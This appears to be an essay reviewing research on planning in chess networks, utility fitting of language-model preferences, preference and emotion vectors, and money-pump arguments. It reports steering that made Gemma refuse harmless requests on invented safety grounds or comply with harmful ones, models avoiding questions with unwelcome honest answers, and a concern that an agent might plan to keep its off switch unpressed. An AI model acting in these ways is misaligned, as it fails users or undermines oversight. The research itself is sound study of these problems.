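Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine built to win games rather than to be studied, combines a neural network with a tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the tree search and studied only the policy network, which assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version does not.

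In one of the puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. The researchers tested this by activation patching, which meant changing a small detail of the position, running the network on the altered board, and copying the activations for one square into a run on the original. In the tenth layer, doing this for the square of the third move had an average effect large enough to reduce the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any square with no special role would, on average, have reduced it from 50% to only about 37%.

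They also found a component that passes information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, deleting one number in this component, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, had an effect larger than cutting a probability from 50% to 18%. A probe could read the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but this varies greatly from position to position.

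Another network from 2024 is often cited as proof that strong chess needs no search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, an engine that searches, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. For a move a in position s, it gives a probability to each of 128 ranges of winning chances, and the player's value for the move is the average

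Q(s, a) = Σ z × P(z | s, a),

where z is the winning chance that a range stands for. The player makes the move with the highest Q. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, though only 2299 against other programs.

The player explicitly maximises over about 30 options because its designers programmed it to, but it compares individual moves rather than plans. It can play without searching only because Stockfish had already done the equivalent of 8,864 days of searching. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) therefore describes the work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network. Leela's policy network also learned by imitating the results of a search, in its case the engine's own, which may be why it looks ahead, while the Sokoban network learned without search results to imitate.

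### When caution overrides the right answer

A network that looks ahead does not always play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's policy network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In one puzzle, the top choices were greedy captures in the early layers, checks at the ninth, a quiet rook move at the twelfth, and the winning knight sacrifice only at the final output. The network seemed to pass through a series of rules of thumb before it reached the answer.

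In other puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. In 87% of them the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. Almost half ended in checkmate. Patching the square of the third move had much the same effect as before, and a probe could still read that move with up to 79% accuracy, so the look-ahead mechanism was still working.

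The researchers suspected a learned preference for safety, which would be useful in most games but harmful when the winning move looks reckless. They found that the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. They then altered a late layer's activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. With this edit, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the edit probably does more than restore answers that the preference for safety had suppressed.

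The network has a second output that estimates the chance of winning from a given position. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the right move than after the move the network chose. The policy network does not use these estimates to choose moves, so it did not make this comparison and then choose against it. But always taking the move with the highest estimate would have solved nearly all of these puzzles, so the policy network evidently does not choose as if it were following that rule.

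*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined a similar mistake in more detail, in a newer Leela network. White could give checkmate at once with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and gave a higher probability, 35.8%, to a pawn capture. When the researchers removed one of White's own pawns, which had nothing to do with the checkmate, the probability of the winning move rose to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn on the board but deleting the activation that detected it had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues concluded that the pawn had led the network to overrate defence.

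They also compared the 100 internal features that most affect each of the network's top two moves. On average, the two sets shared about 7% of their combined features, and less than 2% when the network strongly favoured one move. The network therefore seems to compute its support for each move along largely separate paths. This loosely resembles the bidding that shard theory describes, although each path supports a particular move rather than a lasting value.

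Some rules of thumb are much narrower than a general preference for safety. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) mentions earlier work by Litman on Maia-3, a 5-million-parameter network in which one component has a distinctive role in suppressing aimless knight moves.

### Searching among a few plans

The Sokoban and Leela networks both plan and follow rules of thumb, and it is often hard to separate the planning from the rules. The Sokoban network's tendency to continue in a straight line is a rule of thumb that forms part of its search, while Leela's tendency to play cautiously is one that competes with what its look-ahead finds.

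Neither network could compare every possible plan. The Sokoban network extends only a few routes at a time, using nine layers of computation per move, and Leela's policy network selects each move with 15 layers.

More computation does help. The policy network solved 88.6% of the puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues used, and the full engine solved 99.6% with only 400 steps of tree search. Learned preferences still influence which plans the engine examines, because the search explores a move more if the policy network gave it a high probability. A defender of the maximising picture could reply that the search brings the engine closer to the ideal. Sandmann and colleagues found that the engine recovers the forgotten puzzles if it searches for long enough, but it needs more searching when its suggestions come from the policy network's final layer, after caution has overridden the solution, than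 when they come from the layer before.

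## Do language models' preferences amount to a utility function?

Chess and Sokoban networks choose only moves, but a language model can choose between any two outcomes described in words, such as receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. Researchers can collect thousands of these choices and check whether a single utility function accounts for them. In this research, a preference is a disposition to choose one option over another, and it doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

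### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put 500 such outcomes to 23 language models. Each question described two outcomes and asked which the model would prefer, and the model could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first. They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so they treated the utility of each outcome as a random quantity, normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

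P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution is below z. If x has a mean of 1.0, y has a mean of 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(0.6), so the model should choose x about 73% of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately for more capable models. These models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Tossing a coin for each choice would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. Some utility function can be fitted to any behaviour, but these utilities depend only on the outcome described, so they could have failed to predict the choices. However, averaging over both orders of the options hides any choices that depend on which came first.

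To behave even as if it maximises expected utility, an agent must rank outcomes consistently, and its utility for a gamble must equal the average of its utilities for the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues tested language models on this second condition, using gambles with stated odds, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and events whose odds the model had to judge. For example, a model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should match the weighted average of its utilities for the individual candidates winning. In both tests, the more capable models came closer to meeting the condition.

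The utilities were a weaker guide when models could answer freely. When asked questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. Choices about money also raise a difficulty. When OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, a hyperbolic curve described its choices well. One such curve divides a sum that arrives in n months by 1 + 0.1n. Someone who follows it prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in six months, because the later $1,500 is worth only about $940 to her now. But if both payments are a year further off, she prefers the $1,500, which is then worth about $536 to her, while the $1,000 is worth about $455. Her ranking of the same two payments therefore reverses as they get closer. Mazeika and colleagues only compared money now with money later, so they didn't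 observe whether models reverse in this way.

Some of the fitted values were disturbing. To compare lives in different countries, the researchers fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b to each country, where N is the number of lives saved. If a is 1 for two countries but b is 2.3 higher for one of them, one life there is worth ten in the other, because ln 10 is about 2.3. By this method, GPT-4o would exchange roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The result matters much more if such values guide what a model does outside a questionnaire.

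### Strengthening one feature of an outcome

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argued that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of outcomes is too easy a test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had a language model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, changing a single feature. This gave each outcome a ladder of seven steps, from weakest to strongest. A second model checked the order of the steps, and the researchers kept the 100 ladders that passed.

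They then compared every step with the same 30 statements, 20 times each. The model passed for a given ladder and statement only if it chose each better version at least as often as every worse one. If it chose step four in 50% of trials and step five in 45%, it failed, even if the other steps were in order. The table shows how often some of the models passed, with and without reasoning (working through a question in writing before answering).

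| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller Mini both with and without reasoning. Even with reasoning, it did slightly worse than Llama 3.1 8B, a far less capable model, which passed 60.0% of the time without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models on the outputs of larger ones may make the small models' values more coherent, but they didn't test this. Reasoning greatly helped all three GPT-5.4 models but made GLM-4.5 worse.

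When GPT-5.4 compared two steps of the same ladder directly, it chose the better one at least 99% of the time, so the failures do not come from disagreement about which version is better. It could prefer step five to step four when it saw them together, yet choose step five less often than step four when each was compared with a third outcome.

The pass mark is strict because a single reversal in six steps is enough to fail. If every step had the same independent chance of a reversal, GPT-5.4's pass rate of 41.3% would imply a chance of about 14% per step. Overall, the choices followed the ladders closely. Ajayi and colleagues fitted an equation that predicted choices from the step and the comparison statement, then tested it on new comparisons. Given one trial in which a model chose the ladder's outcome and one in which it did not, the equation gave the first a higher probability of that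 choice 91.8% of the time. This fell to 66.4% when the researchers shuffled the steps.

In another respect, the test is lenient. A model that rejects all seven versions of an outcome passes because it never reverses their order. Opus 4.6's choices changed little on average from the bottom of a ladder to the top, so its high score may partly reflect improvements that did not affect its choices.

These results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues. Two outcomes drawn at random from a varied list usually differ a lot, so a slight shift in how a model evaluates them rarely changes which it prefers. Neighbouring steps on a ladder differ much less, so a shift of the same size can reverse the model's preference between them. A utility function can therefore describe a model's broad priorities well but be unreliable for similar options.

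### How the question changes the answer

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found such shifts by measuring how strongly models prefer one option to another. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each token, it computes a score for every token it could produce next. The probability that it answers "A" is

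P(A) = e^(u_A/τ) / Σ e^(u_j/τ),

where u_A is the score for "A", the sum runs over all possible tokens, and τ sets how random the choice is. Buchanan and Foster treated the scores as utilities. This is always possible for a single question, so they tested whether the scores stayed consistent from one question to the next. For models whose scores they could not read, they estimated preferences from repeated choices.

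The models chose between investments. For example, a model might choose between an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. Such a choice gives evidence of the model's attitude to risk. Suppose an investor values each option at its expected return minus r times its variance. She is indifferent between these two if r is about 2.3, and takes the safer one if r is higher. All twelve models avoided risk, but to different degrees.

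The models' rankings of the investments were nearly free of cycles, and they almost always rejected options that were worse in every respect. But the strength of a preference could change when an option moved to a different position on the list, or when the researchers added a clearly inferior third option. If u_A is 2 higher than u_B and τ is 1, a model choosing between the two picks A 88% of the time. If a third option reduces the gap by 0.5, the model still favours A over B by 82% to 18%. If the gap had been only 0.2, the same change would have reversed the preference, so the inconsistency shows up in close choices, as it did with the ladders.

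Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to have a particular tolerance for risk, and its choices closely matched the target. So training can give a model something close to a stable utility function for a narrow type of decision, whatever its other preferences are like.

Cues about the purpose of a purchase can have much larger effects. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that the average language model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium option after a cue suggesting pleasure as after one suggesting practical use. Calling the purchase a special treat rather than a normal one raised the rate by 248%, and paying with a gift card rather than from a bank account raised it by 36%. A defender of utility functions can redescribe a treat and a routine purchase as different outcomes, as with the choices in Allais's problem, but this is harder for the gift card.

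A defender of the view that models have utility functions can also attribute inconsistent choices to mistakes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) includes random lapses in its account of how a model chooses, so that an occasional lapse does not count as a preference. This is a sensible correction for noise, but random lapses would not shift every model towards the premium option after the same kind of cue.

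Asking a model about its priorities is not a reliable way to learn them. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, had models estimate the probability p that a patient was ill and, separately, decide whether to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. If missing an illness is k times as bad as a false alarm and deferring is not an option, a doctor should diagnose it whenever p × k is greater than 1 − p. With k = 4, the doctor should diagnose it whenever p is above 0.2. The researchers worked backwards from the models' decisions to find the penalties for each outcome that best explained them. The models were substantially but not perfectly consistent. None could describe these penalties accurately, and they struggled to adopt penalties that a user specified.

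Models have a similar problem when they estimate what someone else wants. If a model judges that a woman would pay $50 for a lamp and $30 for a kettle, it should also judge that she would pay $20 to swap the kettle for the lamp. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested such judgments and concluded that no single utility function could summarise them faithfully.

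### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Someone who wants an outcome will usually work harder to bring it about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether this is true of language models. They first used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, the researchers' summary of the work, reports, for example, that the models ranked elephants' lives above cockroaches', but also rated people from sub-Saharan Africa as much more valuable than people from western Europe.

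The researchers then asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese for a supposed competition. They told it that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, such as saving 1,000 people from a terminal illness. They paired entries written for outcomes the model had ranked high with entries written for outcomes it had ranked low. A panel of three language models judged which entry in each pair was better, without knowing what the writer had been offered. Other pairs tested different ways of influencing the work.

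| First version | Second version | First version won |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

Offering the models an outcome they preferred did not reliably change their work, even when the improvement in utility was larger or the models could reason before writing an essay. A plea for effort did make their work longer and better, so they had not already been doing their best. For example, it added an average of 66 words to reports on technical failures.

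This result counts against the idea that a model pursues its fitted utilities in everything it does. Its force depends on what the models made of the offer. For an expected utility maximiser, the benefit of trying harder is

Δp × (U(outcome funded) − U(outcome not funded)) − cost of the effort,

where Δp is the increase in the probability that the outcome gets funded. If a model treats the sponsor as fictional, Δp is zero, and even an outcome of enormous value gives it no reason to try harder. The poorer work for harmful outcomes shows that a stated consequence can affect a model's writing. But developers train models to avoid helping with harm, so this could be a learned reaction to harmful content rather than a sign that the models believed in the sponsor.

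In a discussion of *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a reader raised the related objection that an essay-writing task is hard to keep realistic if the model is told that lives are at stake. The reply was that making the stakes more explicit might let models infer what the researchers wanted. Other tasks might settle the matter, particularly ones in which the model's work visibly causes the outcome.

Preferences seem to influence what models recommend and agree to do more than how well they perform tasks. According to Zhou and Ackerman, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

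Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, went further by making 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a task and a version twice as long, such as converting 10 temperatures or 20. They chose the shorter version more often for tedious work than for creative work of similar length, and this difference was larger in more capable models. In another experiment, models avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Nearly all of them favoured questions designed to elicit the sort of thing they write when given a free choice of topic. Wang and colleagues doubt that developers intended most of these preferences, but could not trace where they came from because they lacked versions of the models from before the final stages of training.

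They also checked whether more capable models are more consistent. When models chose between questions to answer, the more capable ones tended to have fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67), which supports Mazeika and colleagues. Excluding the models that strongly favoured one position on the list weakened the correlation to −0.60. For choices between professional tasks, the correlation after the same exclusion was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

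A preference can therefore affect which task a model picks without affecting how well it does the task. We would expect a single goal pursued in every situation to influence both. The pattern fits better with contextual values, which may be active when a model compares two tasks but not when it writes an essay for an imaginary sponsor.

### A preference vector and its many personas

We cannot tell from a model's choices alone whether it computes anything like a utility. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for one in the activations of Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. They had the model choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, which included maths problems, ordinary requests and harmful ones, and used its choices to fit a utility to each task. They then trained a linear probe, like those used to find plans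 in the Sokoban network, to predict these utilities from the model's activations as it read a single task. They call the probe's list of weights, w, the preference vector. The probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at about 0.87 on new tasks, and at 0.83 when the new tasks were on a topic absent from its training data.

Next, they changed the activations while the model was choosing, adding a multiple of w at the words describing the first task and subtracting it at the words describing the second. Changes of only 6% of the activations' average size made the model choose the first task about 99% of the time. Reversing the signs reduced this to about 1%. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

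A probe could succeed just by detecting what a task is about, so Gilg and colleagues tested whether this one detected an evaluative representation, an internal state that encodes how favourable something is to the agent. Such a state should depend on the agent's preferences as well as the task, so they changed the model's preferences and kept the tasks the same. After instructions such as "you adore cheese", the changes in the probe's reading correlated at about 0.95 with the changes in the model's choices. In another test, the model had to adopt a ten-sentence biography in which they had altered one sentence about the person's interests. The probe ranked the task that matched this sentence first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons.

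The reading also depends on which character the model is playing. By default, Gemma plays a helpful assistant, and the probe's average reading was 4.52 lower for harmful tasks than for harmless ones. When the researchers told Gemma to play an evil character, the reading was 1.15 higher for harmful tasks. The reading of a comparison probe, trained on a separate model that merely encodes the text, did not reverse. The vector seems to represent how the character Gemma is playing would evaluate the task.

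Different personas share part of this machinery. The evil character's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, so a probe that detected only what the assistant likes should have predicted them poorly. The probe trained on the assistant instead predicted them with a correlation of 0.24, which is weak but in the right direction. Changing the activations gave stronger evidence. Across six personas, the vector found in the assistant moved the rate at which a task was chosen from about 5% to about 95%. It could also make the evil character choose harmless tasks against its instructions, so it does more than strengthen obedience to the persona.

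The vector may represent something broader than a preference between tasks. Its reading also separates true statements from false ones. Pushing the activations in the positive direction raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, but also made the model turn down some work as beneath it. Pushing them in the negative direction made it refuse harmless requests on invented safety grounds.

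The vector is not unique either, because other directions at right angles to it also tracked Gemma's preferences. A similar probe on Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger model, predicted preferences even better, with a correlation of 0.94, but adding its vector did not control choices in the same way. When researchers trained Qwen to be a sadist, rather than telling it to play one, probes barely transferred between the sadist and the assistant.

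### Blissful and hostile

Representations of emotions can influence choices too. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which a character felt one of 171 emotions. To get a vector for each emotion, such as "blissful" or "hostile", they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions.

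They then asked the model 4,032 questions, each a choice between two of 64 activities, covering every pair in both orders. They used its answers to give each activity an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" was rated 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities whose descriptions activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to have higher ratings (correlation 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to have lower ones (−0.74).

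To test whether the vectors influence choices, the researchers added them to the activations for only half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by an average of 212 points, while adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons with another would then win about 77% of them with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that had correlated more strongly with preference also changed it more when added (correlation 0.85).

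The model did not carry out any of these activities, so the experiment concerns its stated preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the vectors follow the emotion relevant to the current passage rather than a lasting mood of the assistant. A model can look back over the earlier conversation, so it could keep track of how something is faring without these vectors. But the vectors alone do not provide the continuing concern that Frankfurt and Jaworska meant by caring.

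### A common evaluation is not yet a utility function

The experiments on Gemma and Claude are better evidence for value-like circuits than any pattern of choices could be, because a system can choose as if it were maximising utility without having an internal state that represents how favourable an option is. In the experiments, altering such a state changed the model's choice, which shows that the model's choices depend on it.

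However, a fixed utility function would assign each outcome the same value whatever character the model is playing. Gemma's evaluation depends on both the option and the context, so it has the form V(option, context). We could treat the context as part of the outcome and call V a utility function, but we could not use it to predict which outcomes the model will pursue over a conversation in which its persona changes. An agent with a fixed utility function would prefer to avoid a foreseeable change of persona if the new character would work against its aims. None of these experiments tested whether models have this preference.

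They also don't show that the model searches over plans. The experimenters supplied two options, and the model only had to respond to them. An agent could use the same evaluation to compare two tasks or ten thousand plans. Researchers found evidence of planning in the Sokoban network by watching routes being extended, failing and being replaced by better ones. Testing how a model evaluates finished options doesn't show whether such a process produced them.

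The shared vector is also evidence against the view that each value influences action by a separate route. If an interest in maths and an aversion to fraud worked independently all the way through, changing one direction in the network should affect only one of them. In Gemma, the same direction affects choices about many kinds of task and for several characters. Leela's chess network, by contrast, seemed to compute its support for competing moves along largely separate paths.

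Shard theory can accommodate a shared evaluation, because its values all act through the same planner and so must be combined somewhere. Many separate circuits might each raise or lower a common signal, which would help fill the gap Chan found in the theory's account of how bids combine. To test this, researchers would have to weaken one of these circuits, such as the one for maths, and check whether the model's other preferences stayed the same. The maze researchers did something similar when they weakened the pursuit of cheese and left the pull of the corner intact. The sharing might also be less extensive in larger networks. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model such as Gemma may compress the preferences of different personas into the same part of its activations, while a larger one such as Qwen has room to keep them separate.

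## Would such an agent turn into a utility maximiser anyway?

Gemma evaluated the same task differently depending on the character it was playing, and the pupil who studied in class played games among friends. A more capable agent might not stay this inconsistent, because others could exploit the inconsistency, or the agent could notice it and decide to change. Many researchers expect these pressures to turn any agent with contextual values into a consistent maximiser of expected utility as it becomes more capable.

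### Paying to go round in circles

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson opens his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with a dean who has three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500, and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate starts with the full professorship. He prefers the assistant post to it because the pay is much better. He also prefers the associate post to the assistant one, and the full professorship to the associate one, because each offers more prestige for slightly less money. He pays the dean $20 for each swap. After three swaps he has his original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

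Philosophers call this a money pump. It is meant to show that a pattern of preferences is irrational, because someone who has it could end up paying for something he could have kept for free. The argument works only if the victim knows in advance what offers he will get, since anyone can lose money to an exploiter who knows more.

A candidate who looks ahead can escape the simplest version. Suppose only the last swap costs money. He knows he would pay for it if he got that far, so accepting the second swap means ending up with the full professorship minus $20. He prefers the assistant post to that, so he stops after the first swap and pays nothing.

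Gustafsson therefore describes a pump in which the payment comes first. The candidate again holds the full professorship, and the dean makes up to three offers, each only if he has refused the one before:

1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
2. Take the associate post.
3. Take the assistant post.

If he refuses all three offers, he keeps the full professorship for free. But he would accept the third, so refusing the second would leave him with the assistant post, and he would accept the second to get the associate post instead. Refusing the first would therefore leave him with the associate post, so he pays $20 to keep the full professorship. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, criticise an older pump of this kind for assuming that people would keep trusting their own rationality after acting irrationally. The dean's three offers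 don't need that assumption, because accepting any of them ends the dealings.

The candidate has all his preferences at once, but the preferences of an agent with contextual values may change with its surroundings, which can also cost it money. Suppose the pupil has a ticket for a games day on Saturday, and a classmate charges £1 to swap it for a ticket to a study day and £1 to swap it back. In class she pays for the study day, and at lunch with her friends she pays to undo the swap. After five school days she has spent £10 and holds the ticket she started with. She can't explain this away by treating games in class and games among friends as different outcomes, because Saturday will be the same wherever she made the swap.

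If she foresees what will happen at lunch, she can save her money by refusing to swap in class, or she can swap and then leave the ticket with a teacher. Foresight can protect her from loss, but it also gives her a reason, based on the values active now, to restrain the ones that will be active later.

Gustafsson's argument is about what rationality requires. He does not claim that people with cyclic preferences are likely to meet someone like the dean. How strongly exploitation would push a real agent to change depends on how often it faces offers like the dean's. Similar losses can occur without anyone deliberately making an offer. For example, a man who keeps setting out for the gym and turning back wastes money on petrol.

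### Leaving some options unranked

An agent can also lack a utility function because it does not rank every pair of options. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley imagines someone who has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference, she has a preferential gap. Completeness, the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, rules out such gaps. An agent with contextual values could easily have them, since its values for art and for family memories may not share a scale.

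Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent risks needless losses unless it chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. Thornley went through the theorems they cite and found none that proves this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage are not about losses. Dutch book arguments, which show that someone with inconsistent probabilities would accept bets that are certain to lose money overall, constrain beliefs and not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern needless losses, but it assumes complete preferences. The case for completeness must therefore rest on money pumps, which need assumptions of their own. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three conditions also assume completeness, so his case for those conditions depends on the case for completeness.

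The basic pump involves the egg with a dollar (A+), the egg alone (A), and the album (B). The agent prefers A+ to A, but has no preference between either of them and B. It trades A+ for B, and then B for A. Neither trade goes against its preferences, yet it has lost a dollar.

But the agent doesn't have to make these trades, and Gustafsson doesn't think the scheme is a convincing way to exploit anyone. The exploiter may just end up swapping the album for the egg and a dollar. Gustafsson also argues that a cautious agent would refuse the first trade, because it might lead to something worse than A+ and can't lead to anything better.

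His stronger pump makes use of that caution. The agent holds the egg, and small fees do not close the gap between the egg and the album. It gets up to four offers, and accepting one ends the dealings:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Take the album for free.
4. Choose between keeping the egg for free and taking the album for $1.

At the last offer, the agent might choose either option. Refusing the free album at the third offer could therefore lead it to pay for the album, and couldn't lead to anything it likes better than the free album, so a cautious agent accepts. At the second offer, it has no preference between the album and the egg minus $2, so it might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore cost it $2 instead of $1, and if it ended up with the album instead, that would be no improvement on the egg minus $1. So it pays the $1, although it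 could have kept the egg for nothing.

### Refusing anything worse than what one has passed up

Gustafsson's argument assumes that the rational choice at any point depends only on the options that remain. Thornley rejects this assumption for artificial agents. He proposes a policy under which an agent never chooses anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. In the basic pump, an agent that has given up A+ for the album will not accept A.

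The policy also keeps the agent from losing money to the four offers. An agent that has turned down the free album will not pay for it at the last offer, so it keeps the egg. An agent that has refused to pay $1 for the egg will not pay $2. So if the agent refuses the first offer, it can only end up with the egg or the album, both free, and it has no reason to pay.

Thornley proves that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent knows what trades are coming, can reason backwards, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent passed up X and now has to choose between Y and Z. If the policy forbids Y because Y is worse than X, the agent has to take Z. This would go against its preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X, and the agent would have stopped at X because it would have foreseen that both later options were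 worse.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* extends the result. His agent considers the plans open to it, rules out any that it likes less than another plan that is or was available, and picks freely among the rest. He proves that this agent never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when it doesn't know what will happen.

The drawback is that choices depend on history. Suppose two collectors with identical preferences each own a wedding album, and a dealer offers each an egg for it. The one who inherited her album may accept, but the one who gave up an egg and a dollar for hers has to refuse. Gustafsson would object that the dollar is a sunk cost, which shouldn't affect what she does now. But she has no preference between the album and the egg, so she loses nothing by her own standards if she bases her choice on her history. Whether or not Gustafsson is right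 about rationality, a designer could build an agent that works this way.

A more damaging objection is that the agent's past choices gradually take the place of its missing preferences. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued that Petersen's agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. Petersen also proved that some choices always remain open when unforeseen options appear. If an agent's options fall into several groups, ranked within each group but not between them, the agent can still choose freely among the best of each.

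Petersen and Wentworth are both right about the mule, but they are asking different questions. Petersen's results show that the agent has no hidden ranking. Wentworth was thinking of Thornley's hope that incomplete preferences could produce an AI system that doesn't care whether people shut it down. If the system picks a plan in which its off switch stays unpressed and then works to carry out that plan, we should still worry, even though it might have picked a different one.

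### A committee with vetoes

Wentworth himself had argued that incomplete preferences can be stable. In *Why Subagents?* he interprets a missing preference as a tendency to keep whatever one already has. His main example is financial markets, which are hard to exploit but generally have no utility function, because their choices depend on how they reached their present state. He concludes that any unexploitable system with incomplete preferences can be described as a committee of utility maximisers who trade only if they all agree. Each member of such a committee has a complete utility function, which makes it more sophisticated than a contextual value needs to be.

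Wentworth and David Lorell later argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that such a committee would do better to complete its preferences. A pizza example with made-up utilities shows why.

| | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Second member | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about anchovy. If the committee has pepperoni, the second member vetoes any trade for anchovy, so the committee can't lose out the way the egg's owner lost a dollar. Suppose instead that the committee has mushroom and is offered anchovy for it, with a 50% chance that someone will later offer pepperoni for the anchovy. The second member vetoes the first trade, so the committee is left with mushroom and can't take the later offer.

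Both committee members could gain from a contract. The second member agrees not to block the first trade, and the first member agrees not to block the second trade. They then have an even chance of anchovy or pepperoni. This is worth 2.5 on average to the first member, who would otherwise get 0, and 1.5 to the second, who would otherwise get 1. Under the contract, the committee ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, as it would if it added up their utilities. If always accepting a trade would hurt one of them, they can agree to accept it with a certain probability.

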